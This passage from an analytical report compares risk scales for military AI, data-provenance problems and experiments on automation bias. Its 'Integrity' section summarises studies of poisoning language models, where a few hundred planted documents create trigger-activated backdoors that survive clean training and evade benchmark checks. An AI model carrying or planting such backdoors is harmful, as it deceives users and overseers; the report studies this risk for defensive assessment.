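| 2 | High: semi-autonomous nuclear weapons; armed swarms; fully autonomous weapons on a single platform; the decision-making part of fully autonomous networked weapons | High: permitted weapons that need the strictest safeguards, such as a fully autonomous lethal weapon on a single platform |
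| 3 | Medium: purely defensive autonomous weapons; other semi-autonomous weapons; sensors and launchers of fully autonomous networked weapons | Medium: other permitted weapons, including purely defensive autonomous ones |
| 4 | Critical decision support, such as software that suggests attack options | Critical decision support with a direct connection to warfighting, such as a generative model that plans attacks |
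| 5 | All other decision support, including logistics and maintenance | Software outside warfighting and its support, such as personnel or finance systems |

Panwar divides the weapons further with five parameters:

- organisation: a single platform, a network or a swarm;
- autonomy: semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, or fully autonomous with learning that continues in use;
- target: non-lethal, lethal, or specifically seeking out people;
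- role: offensive or purely defensive;
- destructive potential: nuclear or non-nuclear.

These values allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, which Panwar reduces to ten classes by sorting them on the most important values. A fully autonomous weapon starts in the high tier. It drops to medium if it can only defend, like the guns that ships use against incoming missiles. It rises to unacceptable if it is nuclear, seeks out people or keeps learning after deployment, since learning may change the behaviour that engineers tested. Armed swarms are high-risk because nobody fully understands how a swarm's behaviour emerges from that of its members. Panwar counts a weapon as fully autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it, on the grounds that Panwar thinks supervisors would find it hard to step in during a fast-moving fight.

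Shanahan uses nearly the same parameters and adds reversibility. Jamming a radar, for example, is more reversible than bombing it, because the effects end when the jamming stops. He also wants assessors to consider the urgency of the mission, the readiness of the technology and its users, and the consequences of not using the system. He gives no rule for combining these factors, so two careful assessors could rate the same weapon differently.

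The two officers share a risk scale but disagree about weapons that target people, one of the main disputes about autonomous weapons. Panwar would ban such weapons if they are fully autonomous, although he acknowledges the counter-argument that many weapons are meant to kill people. Shanahan would normally put lethal autonomous weapons in the high or medium tier. He reserves the top tier for systems that an overwhelming number of states consider too dangerous to use or even develop. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

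To check the scale, Panwar applied it to more than 25 existing weapons and seven notional or generic ones. Panwar classed Israel's Iron Dome missile defence and Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone as medium-risk, and the Turkish Kargu-2 attack drone as high-risk. The exercise shows that real weapons can be sorted into the classes, but it doesn't test whether high-risk weapons do more harm than medium-risk ones.

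The sorting also depends on judgment. Panwar gives the American XQ-58 Valkyrie drone and an Israeli drone swarm the same values on all five parameters, yet he rates the Valkyrie high-risk and the swarm medium-risk because he classes the Israeli drones as the sensors and launchers of a larger network. Outsiders would struggle to check such ratings, since autonomy is a dominant factor and operators can often switch it on or off in software. Panwar accepts that only the developer or user would know a weapon's actual tier.

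### A method from climate science

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues assess a weapon together with the place where an army wants to use it. They adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, and apply it only to autonomous weapons.

The method begins with four determinants of risk. *Hazard* is anything about the weapon that could cause harm, such as its autonomy, range, explosive load or poor recognition of targets. *Exposure* covers the people and things within reach. *Vulnerability* is what makes them likely to be harmed, and *response* is what designers and governments have done to reduce the harm. Each determinant consists of several "drivers", which can add up, amplify one another or set off a chain reaction.

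For System D, the drone that finishes an attack after losing its radio link, the hazard includes the warhead and the chance that the software picks the wrong vehicle. Exposure is low on an empty desert road and high in a town on market day. Vulnerability is greater if the people nearby cannot leave or have no hospital. The response might be a function that aborts the attack when the vehicle is a poor match for the target. The drone could therefore be rated differently on the desert road and in the town, but its tier on Panwar's scale would be the same in both.

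Considering vulnerability also accounts for harms that can occur without a malfunction. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on remote warfare in places such as Afghanistan and Pakistan, where the constant threat from drones led some children to stop attending school and caused stress that raised miscarriage rates.

The weapon's own risk also interacts with extrinsic and ancillary risks. Extrinsic risks arise, for example, when allies on a joint mission follow different rules, or when politicians rush a weapon into service before engineers have fully tested it. Ancillary risks come from regulation. A strict rule could block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

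Assessors then estimate the severity and likelihood of a harmful event and look up the result in a matrix. Blanchard and colleagues offer this one as an illustration:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
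| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Suppose a System D drone has a 15% chance (a made-up figure) of hitting a crowded bus instead of its target. The matrix rates this risk "low", even though the harm would be major. Blanchard and colleagues call the matrix a starting point and mention finer, continuous scales as one way to improve it.

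Assessors also adjust the likelihood for the strength of the evidence. They ask how much relevant data they have, whether their assumptions are sound, how well they understand the system and whether experts agree. If engineers tested the drone only in the desert and the army wants to use it in a town, the 15% estimate has weak support. Assessors could then treat it like a well-supported estimate from the next band up, which would make the risk high. This adjustment is useful because armies know least about a weapon when they first decide whether to field it.

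A rating does not settle whether anyone should accept the risk. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum to decide that by deliberation, and the groups they consider relevant include armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations. To make the trade-offs explicit, they suggest a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W(x,y) = (I × Wx) ÷ (C × Wy)

I is the degree to which the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinction. C is the importance, in that situation, of the competing interest, such as national security. Wx and Wy are the general weights the community gives to the principle and the interest. A higher result strengthens the case for protecting the principle and restricting the weapon. If I is 4, C is 2 and the general weights are equal, the result is 2. If the forum also rates the security interest at 4, the result falls to 1. Blanchard and colleagues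 assign no values, because states have not agreed on the level of risk and any numbers could look arbitrary.

One legal objection to this weighing is that humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, however useful, and allows commanders to weigh only incidental harm against military advantage. In the formula's defence, the forum would be weighing the chance of hitting the wrong target by mistake, which exists with every weapon. But the result depends on who takes part, because a state that badly wants a weapon will give its own security a high value. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define the community whose tolerance should count when the risk is international.

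### Assessing capabilities one by one

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, deny that autonomous weapons form a class. People usually classify weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose, and engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any of them. On this view, one cannot tell whether a system is problematic just from knowing that it is autonomous. Few people object to a robot that plans its own route, but many object to facial recognition that picks out human targets.

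Conn and colleagues likewise argue that whether a system raises an ethical problem does not depend on whether it contains AI. A robot can learn to recognise obstacles without raising one, and an anti-personnel mine raises one without any AI. They also warn that decision-support systems may greatly increase civilian deaths while rules on autonomous weapons ignore these systems because people are still formally in charge.

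They would therefore assess each capability and then how the capabilities interact. A public international database would list capabilities with their intended uses, programming techniques and known risks. The developers of each system would keep a second, mostly confidential database that would also describe the system's components, the training users need, and what could go wrong at each stage from design to deployment. This approach follows aviation, where investigators trace an accident through the aircraft's whole life and look for both the technical fault and the people responsible.

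In a worked example on facial recognition, Conn and colleagues ask whether the software can tell that someone is wounded or surrendering, and how much its output influences the person who decides to fire. They also ask what "a recognition rate of 96%" means. If it means that 4% of innocent passers-by trigger a match, a camera that scans 10,000 of them will flag 400.

This approach is more useful for finding problems than for deciding what to do about them. The databases would flag high-risk issues, but Conn and colleagues set no threshold at which a ministry must stop a project or refer it to a minister. The public database would also rely on contributions from developers and governments that have reasons to keep their newest capabilities secret.

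### The four systems compared

None of these works rates the four invented systems, so the placements below are inferences from the works' definitions. The last column adds a ranking by the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an international expert group launched by the Dutch government. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) ranks areas of military AI by how urgently they need governance, using four criteria: how far a use differs from civilian ones, how much harm a failure could do, how much the system depends on machine learning, and how easily problems spread to other systems.

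| System | Panwar | Shanahan | Blanchard and colleagues | Conn and colleagues | GC REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: predicts engine faults | 5 | Probably 5 | Outside scope | Few ethical concerns, but missed faults need recording | Lower priority |
| B: marks changes in satellite images | 5, or 4 in a search for targets | 5, or 4 in a search for targets | Outside scope | Depends on the use | Highest priority |
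| C: nominates targets | 4; 3 or 2 as part of a networked weapon | 4 | Outside scope | Flag the profiling of people | Highest priority |
| D: finishes an attack without a link | 3, or 2 if it must find the target again | 3, or 2 if it must find the target again | Depends on place and evidence | Flag the search for a lost target | Highest priority |

System A ranks last or joint last for risk on every scale that includes it. Panwar explicitly puts maintenance in the bottom tier. Shanahan reserves that tier for software outside "warfighting or warfighting support systems". Transport aircraft do support warfighting, but System A has no direct connection to combat that would justify tier 4.

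GC REAIM gives logistics a lower priority largely because it resembles civilian logistics. The commission also lowers the priority of military medicine because it overlaps with civilian practice, even though it rates the possible harm there as high. This resemblance is reassuring only if civilian safeguards also cover military systems, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. A low priority for new military rules is therefore weak evidence that a use is safe.

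System B's tier depends on how it is used. If it helps a relief convoy find a passable road, it belongs in tier 5. If analysts use it to look for missile shelters to attack, Shanahan's "direct connection to warfighting operations" points to tier 4. Even then, B could stay in tier 5, because it only marks structures, while Panwar's example of critical decision support is software that suggests attack options. GC REAIM puts intelligence and surveillance in the same priority group as weapons because their data feed command systems, where errors can compound.

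System C is in tier 4 as a stand-alone tool, but Panwar also counts the "decision nodes" of networked weapons as parts of weapons. If an army connects C to its artillery so that each target an officer approves goes straight to the guns, C resembles the decision node of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is in tier 3. If the army then removes the need for the officer's approval, C moves to tier 2. The program that scores the targets could be identical in all three cases. Conn and colleagues would examine that scoring in every case, since they list the targeting of everyone with certain characteristics as a known concern about recognition software.

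System D is semi-autonomous, and so in tier 3, while it only follows the vehicle that a person chose. If it has to find the vehicle again, it becomes a fully autonomous weapon in tier 2. It stays out of Panwar's top tier because he does not count attacking a vehicle as targeting people, even if people are inside. A similar drone that had to find a man on foot in a crowd would be unacceptable to Panwar, whereas Shanahan would probably rate it high-risk and permit it. Blanchard and colleagues' method covers D only when the drone both selects and attacks the target by itself.

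### Should all weapons rank above all decision support?

Panwar and Shanahan rank D above the stand-alone form of C, while GC REAIM gives the two equal priority. The difference comes from Panwar's premise that weapons are always riskier. Blanchard and Bruun did not test a scale, but they compared how autonomous weapons and targeting software each lead to unintended harm, which helps in judging that premise.

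Blanchard and Bruun found that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons share many technical weaknesses, including sensitivity to poor data, opaque reasoning and failure in unfamiliar surroundings. With decision support, a person must act on an error before it does harm, which supports Panwar's premise as long as that person really checks the recommendation. Officers may approve whatever the software recommends if targets arrive too fast to examine, or if they trust it more than their own judgement. Blanchard and Bruun say the software is then in effect an autonomous weapon, though a person still formally approves each strike.

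They also found that how dangerous either kind of system is depends on where it is used, what other equipment it connects to, and how its use is authorised. An autonomous gun that defends a warship far from civilian traffic may threaten fewer civilians than a target-nomination tool used over a city, yet the gun is in tier 3 and the tool is in tier 4.

The risk from a system also depends on how often it is used. In the earlier made-up example, System C produced 1,000 nominations, 5% were wrong and tired reviewers caught half the errors, so 25 wrongful strikes followed. Suppose that in the same campaign 100 System D drones lose their links and 5% of them hit the wrong vehicle, causing five wrongful strikes. A single D attack is twice as likely to go wrong as a single C nomination (5% against 2.5%), so Panwar's order is right for one use of each system. It is wrong for the campaign as a whole,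 because C causes five times as many wrongful strikes.

Panwar justifies milder safeguards for decision support partly on the grounds that it has a person in the loop by definition. The semi-autonomous weapons in tier 3 also have a person in the loop, so that cannot explain why they rank higher. They must rank higher because they release force. But the scale leaves a gap because it covers only AI-enabled systems. If C nominates the wrong house and soldiers accurately shell the people in it with an ordinary gun, the only system on the scale is C, in tier 4.

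Shanahan still wants thorough testing in Tier 4, although he thinks armed forces might tolerate more risk there than with weapons. Panwar suggests making explainable AI compulsory in this tier, meaning techniques that show users the reasons for an output so that they can question those reasons. He admits that these techniques are immature and says that, until they improve, commanders need training in when to trust the software.

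Panwar also argues that applying the same strict rules to every system would hold back low-risk ones and weaken the effort on dangerous ones. He thinks talks on autonomous weapons have stalled partly because governments discuss all AI-enabled weapons as one category, and that they could agree more easily on a few clear classes. A defender of uniform rules could respond that overworked reviewers are a staffing problem, which an army can solve without reclassifying the software.

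These replies justify presuming that weapons are riskier, but they don't justify a rule without exceptions. C and D need different safeguards. Limits on area and duration suit a drone, while a nomination tool needs reviewers with enough time and independent sources. But different safeguards don't have to be weaker, and an assessor has to judge staffing as part of a system's use. Panwar could extend his target parameter to decision support by asking whether an output can lead to lethal force and whether it singles out people. A tool that scores individuals for attack would then rank above one that lists empty bridges, and could rank above a purely defensive gun.

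### The small place of data provenance

Data provenance does not determine a system's tier in either version of the five-tier scale. Panwar attributes both the power and the risks of machine learning to systems learning directly from data, which may be biased, unrepresentative or deliberately poisoned. He nevertheless leaves data out of his five parameters because he ranks systems by the consequences of failure. He does say that even bottom-tier systems need vetting for badly selected or poisoned data. Shanahan tells assessors to look for bias when they sort weapons into high and medium risk, but he does not ask where the data came from.

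Blanchard and colleagues list data poisoning as a hazard and data-quality standards as a response, two of many drivers of risk. Their test of background knowledge considers the origin and reliability of the evidence behind a risk estimate, which may be separate from the data that trained the weapon. GC REAIM lists poor data among the common limitations of machine learning, but ranks uses by how much they depend on machine learning, regardless of where the data came from.

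Conn and colleagues discuss data in the most detail. In their facial-recognition example, they ask whether the reference images come from military databases or social networks, how developers test and update them, and whether the data represent the people where the system will be used. But none of the 11 headings in their proposed database for individual systems is specifically about data.

Data provenance can affect how often wrongful strikes happen. Suppose one army trains System C on verified records from the region where it is fighting, and another uses unlabelled material from a different war. If 5% of the first army's nominations and 20% of the second's are wrong, and reviewers in both catch half the errors, every 1,000 nominations lead to 25 wrongful strikes by the first army and 100 by the second, though both tools would be in tier 4. There is still a case for leaving provenance out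 of the first sorting, because an official may have to classify a project before anyone has collected the data, and good records do not make a wrongful strike less deadly.

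## Tests of how data affects risk

The error rates of 5% and 20% in the last example were made up, but researchers have measured how much data can change the performance of real models. Their experiments concern different properties, which the word "provenance" tends to run together:

- rights: whether the user may lawfully hold the data and use them for this purpose;
- integrity: whether anyone has tampered with the data;
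- fit: how closely the data resemble what the system will encounter in use;
- currency: whether the data are still true.

Data can be good in one respect and poor in another. For example, an air force may own and securely store an aerial photograph of the right town, but the barracks it shows may since have become a clinic.

### Integrity

A model learns the patterns in its training examples, including any that an attacker has put there. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model behaves normally in tests without the trigger. Language models are especially exposed because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

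*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

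In fine-tuning, where developers adjust an already trained model with a smaller set of examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that harmful behaviour planted in early training data can survive clean later training, and that ordinary capability tests do not reveal it. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

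Untargeted corruption is easier to notice because it makes the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the corrupted share of the training data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Smooth mathematical models of training predict that a is 2, so cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues explain this by supposing that rare examples carry much of the useful information, and their theory gives exponents below 2. If a were 1.2, the same clean-up would leave about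 a sixteenth of the damage rather than a hundredth.

All these results come from language models. An outsider would find it much harder to edit the repair records used to train System A, although a contractor or disloyal employee could. A language model that summarises intercepted messages for System C is more exposed. An army that downloaded the model, fine-tuned it on clean data and checked its benchmark scores could still miss a backdoor.

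### Fit

An image detector learns whatever features distinguish the objects in its training pictures. These may include the background, the light or an outline that a few branches can hide, and the detector can fail when they change. Most of the tests below report average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and gives fewer false alarms. Some versions of this score are stricter than others, so the drop within each study is more informative than a comparison of scores between studies.

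In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. They had camouflaged test pictures for seven of the types. The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on vehicles with it. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still plainly visible, but the detector had difficulty telling similar types apart. The seven types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which may be on opposite sides of a war. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, so the scores may not hold for pictures taken by drones.

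The team then used AI image editors to add camouflage to the training pictures. The best editor raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. Drawing black bars across the pictures instead of camouflage raised it to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

Using a detector in a new place can lower its score as much as camouflage can. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested four types of detector on aerial photographs of Utah. The team, which included US Army researchers, found that detectors trained on photographs of Utah scored at least 25.7 points higher than the same types trained on photographs of New Zealand, although the photographs had the same resolution. Training on artificial images of Utah closed part of the gap,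 with scores of 68.8 to 75.4, compared with 53.1 to 63.2 for detectors trained only on New Zealand. To make the artificial images, the researchers needed real pictures of Utah and had to know which ones contained a vehicle. An army would likewise need some imagery of a new area before it could use this method there.

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of landmine detectors on pictures that a ground robot had taken of replica mines in Italy. All 35 did worse on pictures from the United States, and their ranking changed. The best detector on the Italian pictures scored 0.908 out of 1, but most detectors from the same family scored below about 0.53 on the American pictures. The best detector on the American pictures scored 0.799 on them, down from 0.880 on the Italian ones, and still missed about a third of the American mines. An army that chose the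 detector with the best Italian score could therefore have sent people into a field with a worse detector than one it had rejected.

Infrared sensors, which armies use at night, have similar problems. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for infrared detection, adding random noise to the images cut one detector's score from 65.5 to 31.2. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) tested a different detector on four datasets, one of which shows tiny ships from space, and its score for marking the right pixels ranged from 0.001 to 0.608. Collections of infrared drone images differ in location, time of day, altitude, weather and sensor. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) identifies these differences as an obstacle to using a detector beyond the collection it was trained on.

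None of these failures required tampering with the data. A perfect record of who took the New Zealand photographs and when would not have improved the detectors' performance in Utah.

### When targets are rare

A detector's alarms can become unreliable in a new place even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector flags 95% of targets (its sensitivity) and ignores 95% of everything else (its specificity). On a battlefield with 10,000 objects, half of them targets, it raises 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct.

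Now suppose the army uses it in a town where one object in a hundred is a target. Of 10,000 objects, it flags 95 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p))

In this formula, s is the sensitivity, t is the specificity and p is the base rate, the share of objects that are targets. If every alarm becomes a nomination and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, there are 25 wrongful strikes on the battlefield and about 50 in the town, even though the town has only one-fiftieth as many targets.

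Real base rates can be lower still. Cars appear in only 1,510 of the 270,557 test images from Utah, so a program that always answered "no car" would be right 99.4% of the time. Fang and colleagues also tried BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that writes captions for pictures. Its captions mentioned a car in about half of the Utah images that contained one, but only about 7% of the images whose captions mentioned a car had one. An army that buys a detector therefore needs to know how common targets are where it plans to use the detector, because a supplier's accuracy figure from a test with equal numbers of tanks and trucks is weak evidence of how the detector will perform in a town with hardly any tanks.

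### Currency

Training data can go out of date when an enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that a system can be ready when an army deploys it and become unready later, because its performance drifts or someone retrains it on new data. The Pentagon's usual nine-step readiness scale can miss this, since it was made mainly for hardware and relies on milestones such as a successful prototype. Browne and Bailey propose continuous monitoring, control over model versions and a separate check that the data suit the mission. They ran no experiment, so their paper cannot show how quickly performance declines.

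The records that a system consults in the field also age. A record states what was true when someone made it. Suppose analysts correctly identify 1,000 military buildings, and each year 2% of those still in military use become civilian. After five years, about 96 entries are wrong:

1,000 × (1 − 0.98^5) ≈ 96

Nobody has altered the entries, and each still has the correct date, analyst and source image. An outdated record led to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A date on a record helps only if someone acts on it. An army could, for example, stop System C from nominating any building not checked in the past month. The army would then miss some genuine targets, and analysts would have to spend time on new checks.

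### Rights

Data can be accurate even when an army has no right to use it, so a breach of rights may not cause any model errors. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes how personal data can reach armed forces through commercial AI. Companies scrape people's information from the web or buy it from data brokers, then use it to train foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Armed forces and their contractors adapt these models for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. A family photograph posted online may therefore have been used to train a military tool without the consent of the person who posted it.

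Khlaaf and colleagues also see a danger to the country that supplies the data. Outsiders can extract some training data by querying a model, even if its developer keeps the weights secret, so an adversary could learn about that country's citizens. They argue that no existing method reliably stops personal data in a foundation model from contributing to military uses. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" a record can make the record easier to reconstruct. They therefore want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets and extending limits on the sale of personal data to cover models trained on it. Without such an extension, a company barred from exporting a database could export a model trained on it. They also warn that governments can buy data from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

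The paper has stronger evidence that personal data enter commercial models than that those data make targeting software more capable. Its main examples of deadly use are Israeli targeting systems in Gaza, and Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that these are not foundation models. The paper also reports no experiment that compares a military tool trained with and without personal data.

Facial recognition uses personal data more directly. Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, says it has collected 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. It scraped the images from the internet. *Stop Saying “AI”* calls the legality of this practice uncertain and the system's overall reliability unclear. An invaded country has a serious argument that identifying enemy agents matters more than the privacy of people who posted their pictures in public. Even if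 that argument justifies Ukraine's searches of the images, a match could still be wrong.

Rare targets are a problem here too. If the software wrongly matches only one unrelated image in a million, comparing a single face with 2 billion images would still produce about 2,000 false matches. These errors and the lack of consent from people in the database are separate problems, so fixing one would not fix the other.

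### Public, licensed, synthetic and classified data

No kind of data is best on all four properties. The tests above mainly concern public and synthetic data, and most of the entries below for licensed and classified data are inferences from how armies obtain that data.

| Kind of data | Rights | Integrity | Fit | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Often unclear for personal data | Anyone may plant false material, but anyone can also look for errors | Wide coverage, but perhaps not of the right place or sensor | Depends on when someone last updated the copy |
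| Licensed | Clearer between buyer and seller, but the people in the data may not have agreed | The seller is answerable, but the buyer depends on its controls | Good only if the buyer specifies the conditions of use | Good if the contract includes updates |
| Synthetic | Fewer real people, though the generator may have learned from scraped images | Depends on the generator and its training data | Can improve if the generator depicts the new conditions well | Can show a new threat quickly, once someone knows what it looks like |
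| Classified | Secrecy does not create a right to collect the data | Fewer outsiders can alter the data or find mistakes | Often good if the army's own sensors collected the data | Can be poor if few people may update the files |

In the camouflage experiment, the image editors drew branches and netting well, but not multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Trained without synthetic pictures, the detector scored 75.4 on such vehicles. Training with the best editor's pictures lowered the score to 70.9, although results varied between runs. Stein and colleagues then adapted the editor with 14 real examples, and the score rose to 76.5. With a larger share of synthetic pictures, the score reached 79.8, but the detector did worse on camouflage overall. The editors were open-weight models, whose developers may not disclose their training data, so questions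 about a synthetic picture's rights and integrity can go unanswered.

Armed forces could avoid some of the problems of public data by training their own models only on military data. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments assess this option, but caution that such models would still make mistakes and could still leak training data through their answers.

The right choice depends on which property is weakest in a particular use. An air force probably has secure and lawful repair records for System A, but they may be a poor guide to a new type of engine. Buying more records of the old engine would not help, but licensing the manufacturer's test data might.

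### What provenance records can prove

Good records can show who collected a dataset, when and where, and what the licence allows. A digital fingerprint of each file can also show that nobody has changed it since a certain date. If someone later discovers a poisoned or unlawful source, the records show which models need retraining. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that military and safety-critical systems normally require such traceability, and that commercial foundation models lack it because so many of the data sources and workers behind them are unknown.

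Records cannot prove that the original data were correct. The landmine pictures came from a published dataset whose creators had described where and how they took the pictures. Lekhak and colleagues checked the pictures one by one and found mines without labels and labels on empty ground. In the American pictures, the codes for the two types of mine were swapped. In the Italian pictures, only 62.1% of the original labels matched the corrected ones, and they covered only 51.1% of the mines.

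Wrong labels also distort the tests used to find bad detectors. Five detectors trained on the corrected labels averaged 87.5 out of 100 on the Italian test pictures when the researchers scored them against the corrected labels, but the same detections averaged 43.0 against the original labels. A buyer who trusted the original test would have rejected good detectors, and different labeling mistakes could make a bad detector look good.

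The researchers could find these errors because the dataset was public and had only 33,771 images. The largest models in the poisoning study were trained on about 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which is far too many for people to check the same way.

### From model error to harm in war

Laboratory tests measure how often a model is wrong on a chosen set of examples. For the earlier estimate of wrongful strikes, they give evidence about what share of nominations are wrong, but not about how many nominations go forward or how many errors people catch. Even the evidence about wrong nominations is partial, because the camouflage test used pictures of military vehicles and so cannot measure how often the detector would mistake a school bus for a troop carrier.

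A detector that has done well in tests may do more harm than one that fails visibly in its first week in a new country, if commanders rely on it for many more attacks. Users may switch off the failing detector before anyone attacks the wrong target. To connect data with casualties, investigators would need to know which model and which records contributed to each strike, what the reviewers saw, and who was killed.

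## Experiments on people and language models in decisions about force

Many rules on military AI rely on a person to keep the risk low. The Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and Panwar's "critical decision support" tier both depend on people catching most of a machine's errors. Researchers have tested whether people do this by giving them machine advice that is sometimes wrong.

People can err by accepting wrong advice from a machine, which is called automation bias, or by rejecting good advice, which is called algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's identification and tracking systems contributed to three deaths, partly because crews habitually relied on the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite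 error aboard the American warship USS Vincennes in 1988. The ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and shot the aircraft down.

### Civilians who received wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment on 9,000 members of the public, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer, with no consequences for mistakes. Some read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", others that it was still being tested.

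Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that further knowledge corrects this.

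The curve shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them, because some of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, hardly better than tossing a coin. They changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with more heavily hidden aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

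*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with higher simulated stakes, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online, all civilians. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The instructions included a reminder that errors could kill children.

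When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second, even though it had told them it could be wrong. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They still used some judgement, since they were less likely to reverse an answer that was correct or that identified civilians.

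The robot's appearance made little difference. A humanoid in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and even a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box led people to reverse 65.1% of their answers. A target-nomination tool such as System C could have the same influence without a face or voice. Participants in the second experiment rated the machine's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, although its advice was random.

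Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, so their results don't show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague. Horowitz and Kahn did include one, and their participants changed their answers most often for a human analyst when they believed the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when they believed it was still being tested. Part of what looks like overtrust in AI may therefore be a general willingness to take advice when unsure. This matters when an army compares System C with the human analysts it would replace.

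### Soldiers, training and explanations

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets earned a little course credit for taking part, whatever their answers.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds and civilians in 9.0%, including rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after statistical adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

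Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap. This is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign anyone to training. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% during practice against the civilians' 52%, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before chatbots became widespread.

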